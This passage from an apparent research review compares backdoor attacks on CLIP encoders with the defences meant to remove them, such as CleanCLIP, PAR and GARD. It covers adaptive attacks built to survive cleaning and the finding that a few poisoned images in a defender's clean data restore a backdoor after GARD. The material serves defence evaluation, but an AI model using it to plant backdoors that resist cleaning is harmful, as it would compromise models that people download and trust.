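The original BadCLIP argument assumed that the gradients do not oppose each other. *BadCLIP++* derives this from a condition on the embeddings:

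$$m>c\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε bounds the distance between the average embedding of triggered images and that of real photographs of the target, and m is the distance between the average embedding of target photographs and that of photographs of other things. The factor c is at least 1 and grows when some changes to the weights move the embeddings much more than others do. Triggered images must therefore lie close to the target's photographs, relative to how far those photographs lie from everything else. In the plots by Liang and colleagues, BadCLIP++'s triggered images form a tighter group than BadCLIP's, centred nearer to real bananas. However, c could be very large in a deep network, which would make the condition hard to meet.

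The proof covers a small step with the ordinary contrastive loss, taken close to the poisoned weights. It doesn't apply to PAR, which moves the embeddings far from their poisoned positions, or to GARD, which adds losses on disturbed images. So the theory helps explain why plain fine-tuning fails, but it isn't a reason to expect PAR or GARD to fail.

### The defenders' own tests

PAR pushes a model away from its poisoned state, so a second poisoning could in principle trick it. If an attacker poisons the cleaned model again, the original backdoored model is one of the places PAR could end up when it moves away from the new one. Singh and colleagues tested this with their striped overlay:

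| Stage | CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| First poisoning | 58.6 | 98.6 |
| First cleaning with PAR | 53.5 | 0.1 |
| Second poisoning | 53.7 | 98.0 |
| Second cleaning with PAR | 48.2 | 0.1 |

The old backdoor did not return after cleaning with PAR, but each cleaning lowered clean accuracy by more than five points. An attacker who could repeat the poisoning would keep lowering the model's accuracy, even if PAR removed every backdoor.

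This is a narrow test. The striped overlay is among the triggers that PAR removes most easily, whereas the striped patch and BadCLIP partly survived PAR on ResNet-50 even though they weren't adapted to it. The attacker also did nothing to make the second backdoor harder for PAR to remove. The experiment rules out one way PAR could fail, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could train a backdoor to survive PAR.

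Wang and colleagues went further with GARD. They assumed an attacker who knows its perturbations, losses and settings, and they adapted both BadCLIP and BadVision in two ways. One strategy aimed to make the backdoor survive a simulated cleaning. The other aimed to make the encoder less sensitive to GARD's perturbations, so that GARD would find less to correct. Before cleaning, all four adapted attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time. These are the attack success rates after GARD, in percent, on ViT-B/32:

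| Attack | Ordinary version | Adapted to survive cleaning | Adapted to reduce sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| BadVision | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

Clean accuracy stayed above 60% in all four cases. However, three of the four adapted attacks did worse than their ordinary versions, so knowing the defence evidently did not help these attackers. In the second strategy, the attacker trains the encoder to stay stable under perturbations, as GARD does, which may have helped the defence.

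The simulated cleaning was also rough. It covered only the next two updates, while a full GARD run takes about 3,100, and it left out how the attacker's changes to the model would alter the cleaning. An attacker using a more faithful simulation would need far more computation but might find a backdoor that survives. GARD's results are good evidence that simple adaptations fail, but they don't show how well it would hold up against a determined attacker.

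InverTune's results are a reason for caution. Its developers tested it against two attacks by an adversary who knew the whole defence. InverTune identified the right target both times and reduced the success rates from 98.58% and 99.34% to 0.13% and 0.01%. But when Wang and colleagues replaced BadCLIP's patch with a whole-image trigger, which required much less knowledge of the defence than the earlier tests had allowed, InverTune picked the wrong target and most attacks still worked.

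Detectors face the same problem. *CLIP-Inspector*, which scans classifiers with learned captions, describes a test against an adapted version of the prompt-based attack by Bai and colleagues, also called BadCLIP. The adapted backdoor was meant to respond only to the exact trigger, so that a reconstructed approximation would not activate it. This change reduced the attack's average success rate from 99.04% to 64.07% on the classes used in training, and from 96.70% to 48.02% on other classes.

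The paper counts eight of the ten adapted models as detected, but by its own criteria the number appears to be seven. Detection requires an anomaly score above 2 and a reconstructed trigger that works at least half the time, and three models do not meet one of these criteria. One strategy is also too little evidence for the paper's conclusion that any attempt to evade the scan must weaken the attack. On a dataset of aircraft, the adapted backdoor still worked 93.04% of the time on the training classes, although the scan flagged that model.

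### When the defender's clean data contain poison

An attacker who can tamper with the data a cleaning method uses may not need to defeat the method itself. Wang and colleagues added images carrying BadCLIP's trigger, labelled as the target class, to GARD's 20,000 clean images, which already included 20 genuine images of that class.

| Poisoned images added | CA after GARD | ASR after GARD |
|---|---|---|
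| 0 | 61.01 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 60.73 | 19.03 |
| 2 | 60.14 | 68.68 |
| 5 | 60.59 | 83.08 |
| 10 | 60.47 | 87.28 |
| 20 | 60.62 | 98.80 |

When one of the 20,001 images used for cleaning was poisoned, nearly a fifth of the attacks succeeded, and with two poisoned images more than two thirds did. Clean accuracy barely changed, so the defender could not have used it to detect the problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that the poisoned images reinforce the link between trigger and target during cleaning. GARD may add to the problem because it treats the embedding of every image in its set as correct, and so trains the encoder to keep mapping a triggered image to the embedding the attacker chose.

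PAR looks more tolerant of poisoned data. When Singh and colleagues mixed 50 images with the striped overlay into 250,000 clean pairs, PAR still reduced the attack success rate on ResNet-50 from 95.6% to 10.7%, with a clean accuracy of 50.8%. With only clean data, it reduced the attack success rate to 0.1%, with a clean accuracy of 53.5%.

PAR's test had a higher share of poisoned data, at one in 5,000. GARD's set would need four poisoned images to match it, which would put the attack success rate somewhere between 69% and 83%. This doesn't show that PAR is safer, because the tests differed in other ways. PAR was tested against a hand-made overlay that it removes almost completely under normal conditions, and GARD against an optimised patch. The tests also used different encoders and data. GARD's data were a small labelled set in which one poisoned image was one of 21 in the target class,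 while PAR's were web images with varied captions. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same backdoored model with the same contaminated data, which neither team did.

Filtering the data first may not be enough. If a defender takes 20,000 pairs from a source in which 0.3% are poisoned, the rate in the BadCLIP experiments, about 60 of them will carry the trigger. The outlier detector DAO caught 72.82% of BadCLIP's poisoned pairs in the tests by Liang and colleagues. At that rate, it would miss about 16 of the 60, and GARD lost most of its effect with only two poisoned pairs.

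Wang and colleagues point out that a set of 20,000 images is small enough to verify carefully. A person checking labels would probably notice a dog labelled as a mushroom, with or without a patch in the corner. A faint whole-image trigger on a real photograph of a mushroom would be much harder to spot. However, Wang and colleagues tested contaminated data only with BadCLIP's patch and false labels.

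## How much zero-shot accuracy does a defence cost?

Cleaning one of OpenAI's CLIP models by fine-tuning it on web captions typically lowers its zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by four to eight percentage points. Most of the loss comes from the fine-tuning itself, and a model without a backdoor loses about as much as a backdoored one. The loss varies for every defence, because a defender can make any of them stronger by accepting lower accuracy. It also depends on the clean data, the task used to measure it, and how the model's developers originally trained it.

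### CleanCLIP at different strengths

Singh and colleagues tried five combinations of settings for CleanCLIP on the same ResNet-50 model with the striped-patch backdoor, using the same number of clean pairs each time.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Passes over the data | CA (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 57.6 | 99.8 |
| 0.00001 | 256 | 5 | 55.5 | 89.1 |
| 0.00002 | 256 | 5 | 53.0 | 62.3 |
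| 0.00003 | 256 | 5 | 49.8 | 16.8 |
| 0.00002 | 512 | 5 | 54.6 | 79.3 |
| 0.00002 | 256 | 10 | 49.7 | 33.0 |

Depending on the learning rate, CleanCLIP either preserves accuracy but has little effect on the backdoor, or removes most of the backdoor but loses nearly eight points of accuracy. Singh and colleagues used the middle rate for their other experiments, so the 62.3% they report for the striped patch reflects that choice.

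At the lowest learning rate, the model lost 2.1 points of clean accuracy and the attack success rate fell by 10.7 points, or about 5 for each point of accuracy lost. Raising the learning rate from the lowest to the middle setting reduced the attack success rate by about 11 points for each further point of accuracy lost, and raising it from the middle to the highest reduced it by about 14. A low learning rate is therefore a poor choice against this backdoor, because the model loses some accuracy and the attack remains almost intact.

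The trade-off also depends on which setting the defender changes. Ten passes at the middle learning rate gave almost the same clean accuracy as five passes at the highest rate, but left twice the attack success rate. CleanCLIP has no single curve relating clean accuracy to attack success, so a sweep over one setting may miss better combinations of the two.

PAR and CleanCLIP are easy to compare on this model because both ended at 53.0% clean accuracy. PAR, which pushes the embeddings away from their poisoned positions, had an attack success rate of 42.4%, about 20 points lower than CleanCLIP's. The standard deviation of PAR's attack success rate over three runs was 6.1 points, so the gap is probably real, although Singh and colleagues give no standard deviation for CleanCLIP.

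On the striped overlay, PAR with CleanCLIP's own learning-rate schedule had a higher clean accuracy than CleanCLIP (55.1% versus 53.1%) and a lower attack success rate (25.4% versus 61.8%), so PAR is the better choice here however much a user cares about accuracy. When one defence has the higher accuracy and the other has the lower attack success rate, one result from each isn't enough to tell which is better, because either might be better at a different setting.

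### Stronger settings for PAR and GARD

PAR's main control is its threshold τ, the distance that the embeddings must move. On ResNet-50, a high enough threshold removed the striped patch completely, with what Singh and colleagues describe as a small loss of accuracy. The trade-off was much worse on ViT-B/32. Raising τ from 2.15 to 2.3 lowered the patch's success rate from 50.1% to 40.6% and clean accuracy from 54.4% to 52.3%. For the triangle overlay, the same change lowered accuracy by 1.1 points and the attack success rate by only 3.5 points.

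Singh and colleagues chose τ = 2.15 on ResNet-50 and used it for the other CLIP encoders too. For SigLIP, whose loss works on a different scale, they chose 3.4 without a search. The same rule then produced very different operating points:

| Model | Trigger | CA, no defence | CA, CleanCLIP | CA, PAR | ASR, CleanCLIP | ASR, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Striped patch | 57.6 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 62.3 | 42.4 |
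| ViT-B/32 | Striped patch | 59.8 | 54.7 | 54.4 | 86.8 | 50.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | Striped patch | 73.5 | 68.7 | 65.8 | 84.5 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | Text overlay | 73.7 | 68.9 | 65.2 | 83.4 | 17.0 |
| SigLIP | Striped patch | 74.8 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 56.8 | 36.6 |
| SigLIP | Text overlay | 74.7 | 68.4 | 69.3 | 87.6 | 30.9 |

On ViT-L/14, PAR removed the striped-patch backdoor completely, but clean accuracy fell by 7.7 points, about a tenth of the model's original accuracy. Singh and colleagues call this loss marginal, which better describes the 2.9-point difference from CleanCLIP than the full 7.7-point drop. Most users would still prefer PAR's result, since CleanCLIP lost 4.8 points and the attack still worked on more than 80% of images. A lower threshold might have removed the backdoor with a smaller loss of accuracy, but Singh and colleagues did not publish a threshold sweep for this model.

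A defence can lose accuracy without gaining protection. Against the striped overlay on ResNet-50, PAR had 53.5% clean accuracy and a 0.1% attack success rate when it used both of its image changes, random noise and blanked-out patches. With noise alone, clean accuracy was lower, at 50.9%, and the attack success rate was almost the same, at 0.2%.

GARD trains the encoder to ignore patches and faint whole-image changes. It has two obvious strength settings: the patch size and the number of brightness levels by which each pixel may change. Wang and colleagues varied them one at a time on ViT-B/32.

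| Backdoor | Setting varied | Value | CA (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVision | – | No defence | 61.30 | 99.56 |
| BadVision | Brightness levels | 2 | 61.77 | 0.65 |
| BadVision | Brightness levels | 4 | 61.11 | 0.42 |
| BadVision | Brightness levels | 8 (default) | 60.39 | 0.63 |
| BadVision | Brightness levels | 16 | 60.04 | 0.05 |
| BadCLIP | – | No defence | 60.58 | 99.94 |
| BadCLIP | Patch width in pixels | 16 | 61.27 | 6.64 |
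| BadCLIP | Patch width in pixels | 24 | 60.07 | 0.53 |
| BadCLIP | Patch width in pixels | 32 (default) | 61.01 | 0.82 |
| BadCLIP | Patch width in pixels | 48 | 60.15 | 0.06 |

Against BadVision, going from 2 to 16 brightness levels lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and the attack success rate by only 0.6. The default of 8 levels was 1.4 points less accurate than 2 levels and no better at stopping the attack. However, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell that 2 levels are enough.

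Clean accuracy dropped by 1.2 points when the patch grew from 16 to 24 pixels, then rose by 0.9 points at 32 pixels. Since a larger patch is unlikely to help accuracy, swings of this size are probably chance variation between training runs. Differences of less than about a point between defences therefore mean little without repeated runs.

### What fine-tuning costs by itself

Applying a cleaning procedure to an unpoisoned model measures how much accuracy the procedure removes when there is no backdoor. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned an unpoisoned ResNet-50 model on clean CC3M pairs. Its zero-shot accuracy fell from 59.69% to 55.38% with CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss and to 55.44% with CleanCLIP. Both drops were about 4.3 points, so CleanCLIP's augmentation loss did not reduce accuracy further.

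PAR gave a similar result. It lowered the zero-shot accuracy of an unpoisoned ResNet-50 from 59.6% to 54.3%, a drop of 5.3 points, while the model backdoored with the striped patch lost 4.6. The backdoored model started lower, at 57.6%, because the attacker had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on CC3M, and the two models ended within about a point of each other.

A user who cleans every downloaded model as a precaution would therefore lose about five points of zero-shot accuracy on the harmless ones too. This is a strong reason to scan first, if the scan is reliable.

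In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the defences lowered clean accuracy more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Averaged over their six backdoored ViT-B/32 models, ordinary fine-tuning on CC3M lowered it by 4.3 points, about three quarters of CleanCLIP's loss and just over half of PAR's. But the defences also gave better protection than ordinary fine-tuning, which left four of the six backdoors working more than 35% of the time.

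Fine-tuning probably lowers zero-shot accuracy so much because OpenAI trained its models on 400 million varied pairs. A few hundred thousand captions from one dataset cover only part of what such a model has learned, and fine-tuning on them can overwrite the rest. Models trained only on CC3M have learned much less that could be overwritten. CleanCLIP lowered one such model's accuracy by less than a point. When Singh and colleagues trained a poisoned model from scratch on a million CC3M pairs, PAR cut the attack success rate from 91.3% to 0% and raised clean accuracy from 5.9% to 6.1%. So a defence that doesn't reduce a small model's accuracy may still substantially reduce the accuracy of a model that people use.

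### The amount and source of the clean data

With less clean data, PAR did worse on both measures. These are its results on ResNet-50, in percent:

| Clean pairs | Striped patch, CA | Striped patch, ASR | Striped overlay, CA | Striped overlay, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 48.4 | 76.8 | 48.4 | 13.4 |
| 100,000 | 48.8 | 56.0 | 48.1 | 0.5 |
| 250,000 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 53.5 | 0.1 |

With 50,000 pairs, the model lost about nine points of accuracy and the striped patch still worked three times out of four. This may be partly because PAR makes ten passes over the data whatever its size, so a smaller set gives the model fewer updates to recover after its embeddings have moved.

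GARD also lost accuracy with less data, though not as much. On the BadCLIP model, clean accuracy was 57.09% with 1,000 images and 61.01% with 20,000. On the BadVision model, the difference was only 0.6 points, but GARD barely weakened that backdoor with 1,000 images.

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Antidote* for tuning only the class prompts, partly because fine-tuning a whole model damages it, especially with little data. Over seven attacks, their method averaged 58.86% clean accuracy and a 0.39% attack success rate. That accuracy applies only to the tuned prompts.

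The source of the data can matter as much as the amount. Singh and colleagues used PAR to clean ViT-B/32 models with either real CC3M pairs or computer-generated images and captions.

| Trigger | Clean data | ImageNet CA | ImageNet ASR | COCO retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patch | 250,000 real pairs | 54.4 | 50.1 | 69.5 |
| Striped patch | 250,000 synthetic pairs | 50.0 | 15.9 | 71.0 |
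| Striped patch | 500,000 synthetic pairs | 48.0 | 3.7 | 69.4 |
| Text overlay | 250,000 real pairs | 56.1 | 37.3 | 70.2 |
| Text overlay | 250,000 synthetic pairs | 49.5 | 5.9 | 70.2 |
| Text overlay | 500,000 synthetic pairs | 49.3 | 5.2 | 70.2 |

Synthetic data lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.4 to 6.6 points more than the same number of real pairs, but did not reduce retrieval accuracy, the share of images for which a correct caption is among the model's five closest. Singh and colleagues suggest that the synthetic captions may be better. Doubling the synthetic data lowered ImageNet accuracy further, whereas more real data had raised it on ResNet-50. This is consistent with the model drifting towards whatever data it is trained on.

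Cleaning with real captions from another source can also reduce zero-shot accuracy. Bansal and colleagues' small models lost an average of 3.8 points when cleaned with either COCO or SBU Captions. Because the two collections are quite different, the identical loss suggests a common cause, possibly the higher learning rate in both runs. OpenAI's model with BadCLIP's backdoor also ended about five points lower when cleaned with these collections than with CC3M.

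CC3M may have an unfair advantage as cleaning data in these tests because the attackers also used it to plant the backdoors. The model has just trained on similar captions, so cleaning with more of them changes it less. Someone who downloads a backdoored model would rarely know which data the attacker used, so their loss in accuracy may be larger than the loss measured with CC3M.

### When accuracy stops being zero-shot

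Accuracy is no longer zero-shot after a defender cleans the model with labelled images from the task it is tested on. This affects GARD in particular, but InverTune also cleans the model with ImageNet images before it is tested on ImageNet.

GARD trains the model on photographs with the same classes, style and even caption format as the test, but not on the validation images, so the test set isn't leaked. On ViT-B/32, contrastive training alone on these photographs raised the BadVision model's zero-shot accuracy from 61.30% to 63.39%, much as it did for the BadCLIP model.

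GARD's cost is better measured against the same training without the perturbation losses than against the undefended models. Against that baseline, GARD loses 1.7 points on BadCLIP and 3.0 on BadVision. Compared with the undefended models, it appears to gain 0.4 points on BadCLIP and lose only 0.9 on BadVision, because the extra training on ImageNet hides most of the cost.

On ResNet-50, GARD lowered clean accuracy even with training on ImageNet, by 5.6 points on the BadNets model, 6.2 on the Blended model and 5.7 on the SIG model. It raised accuracy only on the BadVision model, from 51.16% to 53.97%, but planting that backdoor had damaged the model unusually badly. GARD's near-zero loss of accuracy on ViT-B/32 therefore does not hold for every model.

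Labelled data had a much larger effect when Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned their small poisoned encoders as ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Clean accuracy then depended heavily on the number of labelled images:

| Labelled images per class | Average CA (%) | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot, no defence) | 18.88 | 95.53 |
| 5 | 12.7 | 0 |
| 10 | 21.85 | 0 |
| 50 | 41.01 | 0 |

The defence removed the backdoors almost completely with all three amounts of data. It seems to lower accuracy by six points with five images per class and to raise it by 22 points with 50. Bansal and colleagues therefore call these accuracies "in-domain" rather than zero-shot.

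When Wang and colleagues gave every defence GARD's 20,000 ImageNet photographs, they published only the attack success rates, so nobody can compare the losses in zero-shot accuracy on equal data. CleanCLIP and PAR might have appeared to lose much less accuracy with that data, but they would also have been far less effective, since both left BadNets, BadCLIP and BadVision working more than 77% of the time.

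### Retrieval can lose more than classification

Users also search with CLIP, matching captions to images, and ImageNet accuracy is an unreliable guide to how much a defence harms this. Wang and colleagues tested image-text retrieval on their six backdoored ViT-B/32 models. GARD cannot train on ImageNet for this purpose, because ImageNet has class names but no descriptions, so they cleaned the models again with 20,000 captioned images from CC3M. Averaging their results over the six attacks gives these losses, in points, compared with no defence:

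| Defence | Average loss on ImageNet | Average loss in retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| CleanCLIP | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| PAR | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| InverTune | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| GARD | 1.0 | 3.8 |

GARD lost the least accuracy on ImageNet and the most in retrieval. On the BadVision model, its retrieval accuracy fell from 81.20% to 76.42%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The largest drop in retrieval accuracy was on the SIG model, from 81.12% to 73.45%.

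GARD's two columns, however, describe different sets of cleaned models. Wang and colleagues report ImageNet accuracy for models cleaned on ImageNet and retrieval accuracy for models cleaned on CC3M, so no published model has been shown to reach both figures. The drop in retrieval accuracy may come from the different data, from GARD's perturbation losses, or from both.

InverTune also uses ImageNet images, but retrieval fell by less than a point on average. It changes only selected neurons, for 200 steps, which probably leaves more of the model's other abilities intact. Cleaning with ImageNet images evidently does not have to ruin retrieval, at least when the changes are small. InverTune is less attractive against BadVision, whose trigger still worked about half the time in both tests.

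Defences that use web captions usually reduce ImageNet classification accuracy more than retrieval accuracy. When Singh and colleagues used PAR to clean the ResNet-50 model poisoned with the striped patch, its ImageNet accuracy fell by 4.6 points and its COCO retrieval accuracy by 2.9, from 73.1% to 70.2%. The unpoisoned ResNet-50 model lost 5.3 and 2.8 points. This may be because COCO images have full-sentence captions, like the cleaning data, whereas ImageNet classification requires fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, that rarely appear in web captions.

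SigLIP is an exception. PAR reduced its retrieval accuracy from 85.1% to 72.7% on the model with the text overlay and from 85.0% to 74.4% on the model with the striped patch, but reduced ImageNet accuracy by only about five points. CleanCLIP reduced accuracy by about five points in both tests, so the larger retrieval loss seems specific to PAR, possibly because its threshold was not tuned.

The measured loss also depends on how retrieval is scored. On the ViT-B/32 model with the striped overlay, PAR lowered COCO retrieval accuracy by 3.2 points when a correct caption anywhere in the top five counted as a success. When only the top caption counted, accuracy fell by 7.5 points, from 47.4% to 39.9%, whereas with CleanCLIP it was 45.9%. PAR often kept a correct caption in the top five but not in first place, and top-five scoring doesn't count that as an error.

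### How the original training changes the cost

Cleaning can lower zero-shot accuracy much more if a model's developers used a stronger training objective. Verma et al. trained poisoned ResNet-50 models from scratch, some with only CLIP's contrastive loss and others also with the kind of augmentation loss that CleanCLIP adds for cleaning. Adding this loss during training normally gives a more accurate model.

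One training example in 2,000 carried a noise patch, and every model had an attack success rate above 99%. Verma et al. then ran CleanCLIP on 100,000 clean pairs for 20 passes, trying up to 14 learning rates in some experiments. They measured clean accuracy and attack success after every pass and counted a model as clean if its attack success rate was 5% or less. The last column gives the highest clean accuracy among the models that met this standard.

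| Training data | Training loss | CA before cleaning (%) | Best CA with ASR ≤ 5% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million pairs | Contrastive only | 16.00 | 16.49 |
| 3 million pairs | Contrastive and augmentation | 17.04 | 14.16 |
| 6 million pairs | Contrastive only | 23.76 | 24.04 |
| 6 million pairs | Contrastive and augmentation | 23.86 | 13.05 |

Cleaning did not reduce the accuracy of the models with the ordinary loss, but those with the combined loss lost 17% of their accuracy on the smaller dataset and 45% on the larger one. Verma et al. chose models for their similar starting accuracies, so the difference can't come from one kind being better at ImageNet to begin with. The two kinds did train with different batch sizes, 256 and 128, which could have contributed.

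A likely explanation is that a model trained with the augmentation loss already matches images with their altered copies while keeping its backdoor, so more training with that loss changes it little. CleanCLIP then needs a learning rate high enough to damage the rest of the model in order to remove the backdoor. Bansal and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since a model they trained on poisoned data with both losses still had a working patch backdoor.

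The pattern also appeared when Verma et al. planted the backdoor by fine-tuning OpenAI's model on 6 million pairs, 3,000 of them poisoned, using either the contrastive loss alone or the combined loss. Both versions had about 60% clean accuracy before cleaning. Reducing the attack success rate to 5% removed 17% of that accuracy with the contrastive loss alone and 33% with the combined loss, which would leave roughly 50% and 40% clean accuracy. Both versions started from the same OpenAI model, so an attacker who publishes a model could make removing its backdoor more damaging to accuracy just by changing the loss used for poisoning. The combined loss did make the backdoor slightly weaker at the start, with an attack success rate of 90% instead of 99%.

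Even the smaller of these losses, about ten points, is far above the 1.4 points lost in the original CleanCLIP experiment on OpenAI's model, which also used a noise patch. But that experiment left the attack working 17% of the time. The poisoning and cleaning data also differed, so the gap does not exactly measure the accuracy lost in cutting attack success by the last 12 points. Still, it suggests that removing what remains of a backdoor can reduce accuracy several times as much as removing most of it.

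In practice, a defender would probably lose more zero-shot accuracy than Verma et al. report. Verma et al. knew the trigger, so they could measure the attack success rate after every pass and pick the best model afterwards. A defender who has downloaded a suspect model can measure only clean accuracy, which doesn't show when the backdoor is gone. They must either stop early and risk keeping the backdoor, or continue and risk losing accuracy unnecessarily.

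## Why do published results disagree, and what would a fair comparison require?

BadCLIP's optimised patch still fools models cleaned with CleanCLIP, but its published success rates range from 20% to 90% on ResNet-50 and from 20% to almost 100% on ViT-B/32. Part of the disagreement comes from how each team ran CleanCLIP. Singh and colleagues applied it to the backdoored model released with BadCLIP and got less than half the attack success rate that BadCLIP reported, at nearly the same clean accuracy. Nobody has run the experiments that would explain the rest of the disagreement.

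### BadCLIP cleaned by CleanCLIP

These are the published results for ResNet-50. Attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy (CA) are in percent, learning rates are in millionths, and a dash marks a missing value.

| Source | ASR | CA | Clean pairs | Learning rate | Batch size | Passes | Target | Who trained the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, *BadCLIP* | 89.60 | 53.98 | 100,000 from CC3M | – | – | – | banana | Same team |
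| Liang and colleagues, *BadCLIP* | 87.21 | 49.52 | 100,000 from SBU | – | – | – | banana | Same team |
| Liang and colleagues, *BadCLIP++* | 89.60 | 53.98 | 100,000 from CC3M | 4.5 | 64 | 10 | banana | Same team |
| Sun and colleagues | 75.17 | 54.18 | 500,000 from CC3M | – | – | – | mushroom | Same team |
| Singh and colleagues | 40.1 | 53.8 | 250,000 from CC3M | 20 | 256 | 5 | banana | BadCLIP's developers |
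| Wang and colleagues | 19.97 | 52.38 | 500,000 from CC3M | 4.5 | 64 | 10 | mushroom | Same team |

On ViT-B/32, every team trained its own poisoned model:

| Source | ASR | CA | Clean data | Learning rate | Batch size | Passes | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 99.92 | – | 20,000 ImageNet photographs | 4.5 | 64 | 10 | mushroom |
| Sun and colleagues | 79.36 | 53.16 | 500,000 pairs from CC3M | – | – | – | mushroom |
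| Wang and colleagues | 77.48 | 54.78 | 500,000 pairs from CC3M | 4.5 | 64 | 10 | mushroom |
| Singh and colleagues | 19.6 | 55.2 | 250,000 pairs from CC3M | 20 | 256 | 5 | banana |

The 89.60% appears in at least four papers but is probably a single measurement. *BadCLIP++* repeats both the attack success rate and the clean accuracy from *BadCLIP*, so the settings it lists may also describe the original run. The same two numbers appear in the papers that introduced ABD (Kuang and colleagues) and CASCADE (Chen and colleagues).

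Chen and colleagues write that they re-implemented the competing defences with official code under the same settings. But their CleanCLIP results for the BadNets, Blended and SIG triggers match those in *BadCLIP* to two decimal places, and six of their CleanerCLIP results match those of Xun and colleagues. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce these matches, since Chen and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the training pairs and the two earlier teams poisoned 0.3%. The table from Chen and colleagues therefore seems to compare defences that different teams ran on different backdoored models.

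### Which causes have experiments isolated?

Singh and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. They cleaned the same ResNet-50 model that BadCLIP used, so the gap of nearly 50 points between the two results must come from the cleaning.

Singh and colleagues attribute the improvement to their better settings, but they also used 250,000 clean pairs, compared with the 100,000 reported in the main text of *BadCLIP*. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each of the learning rate, the batch size and the extra data. The learning rate probably contributed a lot, since changing it alone had a very large effect on the striped patch.

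The source of the web captions mattered much less. Liang and colleagues found that using SBU Captions instead of CC3M lowered the attack success rate by only 2.4 points.

The choice of target is also an unlikely explanation for this pairing. Sun and colleagues planted BadCLIP in ResNet-50 with four different targets and cleaned each model with CleanCLIP. After cleaning, the attack success rate was 75.17% for "mushroom", 74.85% for "banana", 72.82% for "lemon" and 77.75% for "ski". The target mattered more for PAR, which left an attack success rate of 11.72% for "ski" and 36.07% for "lemon". Testing only one target could therefore make PAR look much better or worse than it usually is.

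Sun and colleagues also varied the encoder. After CleanCLIP, BadCLIP's success rate was 42.53% on ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, and 75% to 80% on ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. The encoder can therefore change the result by more than 30 points within one team's experiments. But teams disagree about whether ResNet-50 or ViT-B/32 is harder to clean. Singh and colleagues found a lower success rate on ViT-B/32 than on ResNet-50, while Wang and colleagues found that the rate on ViT-B/32 was almost four times as high.

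### Which causes are only possible?

The hardest gap to explain is between Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues on ResNet-50. Both teams used "mushroom" as the target and cleaned with 500,000 CC3M pairs, yet the attack success rate after CleanCLIP was 75.17% in one study and 19.97% in the other. On ViT-B/32, their results differed by less than two percentage points.

Their results for ordinary fine-tuning on ResNet-50 are close (86.03% and 89.68%), but the second number may be a copying error. Wang and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 56.99% beside it, the same value they list for ViT-B/32, whereas their other five ResNet-50 models ended between 54.56% and 54.81%. If the number is correct, the close results might suggest that the two backdoors were about equally strong and that only CleanCLIP differed.

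The amount of training during cleaning could explain some of the differences. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates gives a rough measure of how far cleaning can move a model's weights, ignoring that the rate falls during training. Singh and colleagues use 250,000 pairs in batches of 256 for five passes, which gives about 4,900 updates and a product of 0.098. The product is 0.070 for the settings in *BadCLIP++* and 0.35 for those of Wang and colleagues.

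On ResNet-50, the attack success rate is lower where there is more movement: 89.60% at 0.070, 40.1% at 0.098 and 19.97% at 0.35. This pattern does not hold on ViT-B/32, where Wang and colleagues' cleaning left about four times the attack success rate of Singh and colleagues', although its product was again more than three times as large.

Differences between the poisoned models may explain that reversal. Singh and colleagues planted their ViT-B/32 backdoor by training for five epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5, with 0.5% of pairs poisoned. Wang and colleagues trained for ten epochs at 1e-6, with 0.3% poisoned. They also departed from the original attack by choosing the images to poison at random and placing the patch in the bottom-right corner. Before cleaning, Wang and colleagues' attack worked 99.94% of the time and Singh and colleagues' worked 95.0% of the time, so Singh and colleagues'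 backdoor may have been weaker.

Cleaning each team's model with each team's settings, four runs in all, would separate the effect of the poisoned model from the effect of the cleaning. If one model stayed at around 77% with both settings and the other at around 20%, the difference would come from how the teams planted the backdoor.

Results for other defences disagree in similar ways. CleanerCLIP reduced BadCLIP's attack success rate on ResNet-50 to 17.85% in its developers' experiments, 21.16% in those of Sun and colleagues and 1.61% in *BadCLIP++*. The published rates for PAR on the same encoder are 30.4%, 17.78% and 2.50%.

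### Who tunes the defences?

Researchers usually tune their own defence carefully and have less reason to do the same for its competitors. This may explain why BadCLIP's success rate on ResNet-50 was 0.49% when InverTune's developers tested their defence against it, but 6.06% when Wang and colleagues did. However, PAR's worst result on ResNet-50 came from its own developers, so a poor result from another team isn't always a sign of poor tuning.

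Singh and colleagues used a more careful procedure than most. They tuned CleanCLIP, RoCLIP and PAR on the striped patch with ResNet-50, matching PAR's clean accuracy to CleanCLIP's, then kept nearly the same settings for every other trigger and encoder. This avoids tuning a defence with information about each trigger that a real defender would not have. By contrast, Xun and colleagues rewrote three times as many captions per pass for BadCLIP as for the other attacks.

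Tuning a defence on one attack produces settings that suit that attack. The striped patch is hard to remove, so tuning on it favours strong cleaning. Tuning CleanCLIP on a noise patch might have led to a lower learning rate, which would have kept more accuracy but left more of BadCLIP in place. Matching clean accuracy on one model also doesn't keep it matched on others, as PAR's larger accuracy loss on ViT-L/14 showed.

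Most other comparisons report a single operating point for each defence and attack, so readers can't tell whether a defence is weak or its strength was set too low. A full trade-off curve would show which. The problem is worse when researchers run a competing defence outside its usual settings, as Wang and colleagues did when they ran PAR with a reduced learning rate.

### What happens when every defence gets the same data?

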